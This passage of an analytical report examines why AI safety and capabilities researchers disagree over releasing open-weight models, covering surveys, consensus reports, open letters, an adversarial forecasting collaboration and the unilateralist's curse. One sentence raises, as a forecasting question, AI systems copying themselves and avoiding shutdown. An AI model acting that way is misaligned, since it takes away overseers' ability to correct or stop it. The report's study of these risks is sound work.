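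None of these surveys, and apparently no other published survey, measured what safety researchers believe capabilities researchers think about open weights, or the reverse. Michael and colleagues came closest, but they did not separate the two groups, and they finished their survey before ChatGPT was released.

### Do the groups already understand each other?

The two groups may understand each other and still want different things. Suppose both accept that publishing a model would create a 1 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, and would save 400,000 lives a year through better medicine. The expected deaths are 300,000 a year, so publication would save a net 100,000 lives a year on average. One researcher might support publication for that reason, while another might refuse to risk a catastrophe of that size. More discussion of the facts would not bring them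 together, because they already agree on the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats tolerance for risk as part of the decision.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The two sides often agree on how to assess a release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus on judging openness by its marginal risk, but the dispute continued. Amodei and his critics have also answered each other's arguments in enough detail to show that they know them.

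People who expect very capable AI can still draw opposite conclusions about what to do, perhaps because they value different things or disagree about whether anyone can control it. The safety researchers in Field's survey expected more from existing methods than their colleagues did, and most wanted to build AGI "eventually, but not soon". But Tech Brew (2025) reported that in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, people who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development.

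There is less evidence that researchers' views simply follow their employers' interests. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly on what researchers should share. Schuett and colleagues found that staff of leading laboratories supported the 50 safety practices more strongly on average than academics did. But both surveys predate the current commercial fight over open weights, and neither shows how executives decide what to release.

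Different explanations probably apply to different people. Company leaders who have read each other's statements and still disagree are more likely to differ in their interests, values or trust in each other's evidence than to misunderstand each other. Misunderstanding is more plausible among the thousands of researchers who follow the debate through headlines and social media. Nobody has collected the data needed to confirm either guess.

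### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A survey could put the same two questions to safety and capabilities researchers. Each researcher would estimate the probability of a precisely defined event, such as a specified rise in serious attacks within a year of a model's release, and say whether a developer should publish a model with stated harms and benefits. Each would then predict the other group's answers. A randomly chosen half would learn the other group's actual answers, and everyone would answer again some weeks later.

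| Result | If they misunderstand each other | If they knowingly disagree about facts | If they differ in values or interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the other group's answers | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Whether to publish the model with known effects | Groups agree | Groups agree | Groups disagree |
| Change after learning the real answers | Large | Small | Small |

To separate values from interests, researchers could compare the answers of people who own shares in AI companies with those of people who don't, and anonymous answers with signed ones. Under Aumann's theorem, people who start from the same beliefs and update them rationally can't give different probabilities once their answers are common knowledge. If safety and capabilities researchers still gave different probabilities at that point, they would have to be starting from different beliefs, reasoning differently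 or distrusting each other's answers.

The survey could also ask each group to predict the other's predictions. For example, capabilities researchers might know that most safety researchers oppose a general ban, while safety researchers wrongly assume that capabilities researchers don't know this. That would be mutual knowledge without common knowledge, and ordinary opinion polls would miss it.

Such a survey would need a random sample of only about 100 people from each group to measure that group's opinions to within roughly 10 percentage points. Field could have had at most ten safety researchers, and a sample of ten has a margin of about 31 points. Getting a representative sample to answer would be harder, since in most of the large surveys of AI researchers only 5 to 17 per cent of those eligible or invited took part.

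## Attempts to build common knowledge and what they achieved

People were trying to bring safety and capabilities researchers together before ChatGPT. Hardly any of them measured what the two groups believed beforehand, so nobody knows how much these efforts changed opinions. It is easier to find out who took part, what they agreed on, whether they agreed publicly, and whether anyone acted on it.

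### Private conversations and demonstrations

Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022), in *Ways to buy time*, suggested how safety researchers might win over the people building advanced AI. They thought AGI was probably 5 to 15 years away and wanted to delay it to give safety researchers more time to work. People could use the same methods for open-weight models, though the three were not writing about those.

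*Ways to buy time* proposed one-to-one talks, demonstrations of alarming behaviour in existing models, and events where both groups would discuss the dangers. It suggested that the talks could help each side understand the other's cruxes, the points on which a change of mind would change the conclusion. It also warned that badly prepared outreach could lose safety researchers the respect of the people they wanted to persuade.

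Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to Orpheus16 and colleagues that very few people could do this well. He had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave one that he did not consider clearly flawed. Many of the others had no good answer to a simple objection: InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, already did roughly what its users wanted when it could, so why wouldn't a larger version? Shah feared that large-scale outreach would at best slow AI by spreading "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs". He also expected the most viral demonstration to dominate the debate, even if it was not the most accurate. He preferred that people join AI companies' safety teams.

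Shah's test was small, and he was the only judge. One commenter thought he could learn to make a convincing case in one to three months, so some of the failures may have come from lack of practice. In January 2024 another commenter, Nicholas Kross, thought events had proved Shah right. He had the impression that educated people online had come to see warnings of extinction as hype meant to achieve regulatory capture.

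In a comment quoted in *Ways to buy time*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that people doing outreach had distorted the case for AI risk to fit the format of machine learning papers. He said this produced "terrible papers with terrible pedagogy" and left some readers thinking that OpenAI had already aligned its language models. A capabilities researcher who has seen only the distorted version may reject it for good reasons and wrongly assume that the same objections apply to the original argument.

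A good private conversation can help two researchers understand each other, but a researcher at a rival company has no reason to think they do. Public demonstrations can reach everyone at once. They also work better for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a sceptic can download the model and repeat the test, which makes a misleading demonstration easier to expose.

### Meetings and joint documents

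On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) published the results. Two larger efforts followed in 2026: the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities published in July after a two-day meeting in May.

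| Attempt | Who took part | What they agreed | Sign that anyone used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Convening | More than 45 people; the authors include staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Hugging Face | Five research priorities for making open AI systems safer | Informed parts of France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | More than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies | AI is improving faster than many experts expected; methods for managing its risks are improving but insufficient | Tse and colleagues drew on it for their framework |
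| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei | Managing the risks of open-weight models is an "area of mutual interest" | Tse and colleagues drew on it too |

The Columbia Convening, part of a series that began alongside Mozilla's 2023 statement, started from the view that openness helps safety. François and colleagues asked how developers could use open models safely, and found that developers lacked good tests in many languages and good defences against instructions hidden in a model's input. They did not try to settle which models a developer should withhold. A safety researcher who fears biological weapons could support all five of the convening's priorities and still disagree with the other participants about whether to release the next model.

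An earlier meeting in the series dealt with vocabulary. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to describe how open a model is. Its co-authors include LeCun, Lambert and Kapoor. A shared vocabulary is a modest achievement, but it can prevent some confusion over what counts as open.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had writers from both sides of the open-weights debate. They included Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on withholding dangerous models, and Kapoor and Bommasani, who had found part of her argument incomplete in a paper of their own. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Hugging Face were among the reviewers. People who had criticised each other's work were able to produce a shared account of the evidence, so misunderstanding is probably not the main thing dividing them.

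The contributors still disagreed about how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether current safeguards will be adequate. A developer has to judge all three before publishing a dangerous model's weights. The report also makes no policy recommendations, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so readers cannot infer from the list of names that Seger or Kapoor accepts a particular sentence. Both groups can draw on the report for shared evidence, but they learn much less from it about each other's positions.

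The Singapore Consensus deals with open weights more directly. It treats open-weight models as an "area of mutual interest", where competitors can cooperate without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. It gives three reasons: the models cross borders, nobody can monitor their misuse, and no single developer can control them. It also accepts that publishing some models could enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed could hinder science or concentrate power.

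The meeting's participants agreed on research priorities, such as worst-case tests before release, better filtering of training data, and tools for tracing altered models. Policy was outside the meeting's scope. Research priorities are relatively easy to agree on because they don't require anyone to give up a release. This may also be why Casper and colleagues could recruit such a varied group of co-authors for their list of open problems.

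The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI is the best evidence that these discussions affected a developer's release decisions. Tse and colleagues cite both 2026 documents. They also gathered comments at workshops in Paris and Shanghai and received feedback from Casper. The framework goes further than either document by specifying when a developer should suspend a release. But Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in stages three months earlier, so the framework may partly describe what the company was already doing.

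### Open letters

Signing an open letter means publicly endorsing its exact words, whereas contributing to a long report does not. The usual weakness of such letters is that everyone who signs already agrees. The industry letter of July 2026 showed safety researchers what supporters of open weights wanted, and Amodei told those supporters what he wanted in his reply, but neither document was signed by both sides.

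In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) compared the two letters with a third, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. Its 1,324 signers all worked at frontier AI companies and included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

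People at competing companies signed this letter. A model developer at OpenAI can see that counterparts at Anthropic share the worry, and knows that they can see the same about OpenAI. That is common knowledge in the weaker sense. But the letter is about AI systems that speed up AI research, and it mainly asks for government action. A developer can't learn from it whether rivals would withhold dangerous weights.

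A similar letter about open weights would need a concession from each side. Safety researchers might acknowledge that developers should remain free to publish most models, and capabilities researchers might acknowledge that developers should withhold some. Many people on both sides have already made these concessions separately. If they all signed a letter containing both, each could be confident that the others accepted them.

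### An experiment in structured disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one held in April and May 2023. Its 22 participants disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events.

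| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 experts in the field | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

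Participants' views barely changed, and many did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Yet each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Aumann's theorem assumes that people share the same starting beliefs, which these groups did not seem to do.

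The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points. One strong question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views, which supports Orpheus16 and colleagues' emphasis on demonstrations.

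Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. If researchers are influenced by people they respect, a public change of mind may persuade them more than another argument would. Lambert's partial retraction in October 2026 could therefore influence capabilities researchers whom no safety researcher could persuade.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented the project as a study of "the limits of adversarial collaboration". The results may not apply to the debate over open weights, because most of the sceptics were forecasters, not capabilities researchers, and the main question was about the year 2100. Much of the open-weights debate is about the next few years, so a short-term prediction could settle more of it.

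### A prediction both sides could sign

The prediction that Lambert attributed to his opponents had no deadline and no measure of damage. Both sides could avoid that problem by agreeing on the wording before the period begins. The following is a draft, and its thresholds are only suggestions:

> In the year from 1 April 2027, at least three cyberattacks will each interrupt hospital care, electricity, water or payments for more than 100,000 people for at least 24 hours. In each case, investigators will find that the attackers used an open-weight model, running on computers they controlled, to break into the victim's systems or spread through them.

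Each side would choose one specialist in investigating attacks, those two would choose a third, and a majority would decide. If they could not identify the model used in more than half of the sufficiently serious attacks, the result would count for neither side. Without this rule, capabilities researchers could win merely because downloaded models leave no logs with the developer.

Before the start, each signer would publish a probability and say what they would do if the result went against them. A capabilities researcher might promise to support mandatory tests of retrained models before release. A safety researcher might promise to stop opposing the release of models about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.

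Suppose safety researchers put the chance of the attacks at 40 per cent, capabilities researchers put it at 5 per cent, and an observer thinks each group is equally likely to be right. If the attacks happen, the observer's confidence in the safety researchers' view should rise from 50 to 89 per cent (0.40/0.45). If they don't, it should fall only to 39 per cent (0.60/1.55). A year without attacks would therefore be evidence for the capabilities researchers' view, but it would take several such years to make a strong case.

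The draft does not measure marginal risk, because the attackers might have succeeded with a closed model. A second prediction could cover misuse of closed models, if their providers agreed to publish the figures. The signers might also want a question about safeguards, such as whether any will survive six months of attacks by outside teams with $1 million to spend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most informative questions for one group were often not the most informative for the other, so each side should choose some of the questions. For biological weapons, years without an attack are weak evidence, so the signers could instead predict the result of a large laboratory trial.

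Signing would be useful even before the results came in. Each group would know the other's probabilities and what would change its mind, and would know that the other group had the same information.

### One mistaken release is enough

Even if nearly all developers agreed to withhold dangerous weights, one of them could still publish by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. One of its examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who in 1859 thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

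In their model, everyone wants what is best for the world but judges the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful, and each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*. For 20 developers that each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

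| Developers able to release | Chance of a mistaken release if each errs 5% of the time | If each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

In the two-developer game, a developer released because it doubted that its rival would hold back. Here, a developer that thinks the others are too cautious may release even when it is certain they will all hold back, so reassuring developers about one another's intentions does not solve this problem.

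The 64 per cent figure holds only if the errors are independent. Developers that rely on the same tests tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one errs but raises the chance that many err together. There may also be fewer than 20 developers able to build a model that dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the risk that one member of a group acts on a mistaken judgement. First, the members can share their evidence and reasoning. If that cut each developer's chance of error from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of a mistaken release among 20 independent developers would fall from 64 to 18 per cent. Second, a developer can consider what it would imply if no other developer thought the release was safe, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. Third, the group can vote and accept the result. If each of the 20 developers had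 a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that a majority would be wrong is less than one in a billion.

Requiring unanimous approval would instead make it too easy to block safe models. If each developer had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would block it. Supporters of openness might also object that progress often depends on people who defy a consensus. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They accept that such acts may have done more good than harm, but argue that the bias towards acting still exists and can do harm.

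Common knowledge could help with all three remedies. A developer can learn from its rivals' restraint only if it knows the reason. Closed companies have a commercial reason to keep their weights private, so their restraint is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. If a company announced that it had tested a retrained version and found that it gave attackers significant help, other developers would have a reason to check their own models. A developer that still wanted to publish would at least know that it was disagreeing with others who had seen similar evidence.

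Scientists have done something like this before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on safety guidelines. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that when only national rules apply, the country most in favour of an action is the most likely to allow it. An agreement among American companies on open-weight models would leave developers in other countries to decide whether to release them.

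Chinese developers have joined some of these efforts. Staff from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and Z.AI worked with Concordia AI to write its own framework. China also nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the report's industry reviewers include no Chinese AI developer. Neither that report nor the Singapore Consensus lists a contributor from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which published the leading open-weight model of late 2026.

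The effect of such an absence depends on what the missing developer believes. Suppose 19 developers share their evidence and each has a 1 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous model by mistake. If a twentieth stays outside and has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of the 20 publishes a dangerous model is about 22 per cent. If the twentieth rejects the others' view of the danger and has a 50 per cent chance, that total rises to about 59 per cent. Moonshot AI tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, which suggests that it already accepts part of the argument, so inviting it may be useful.
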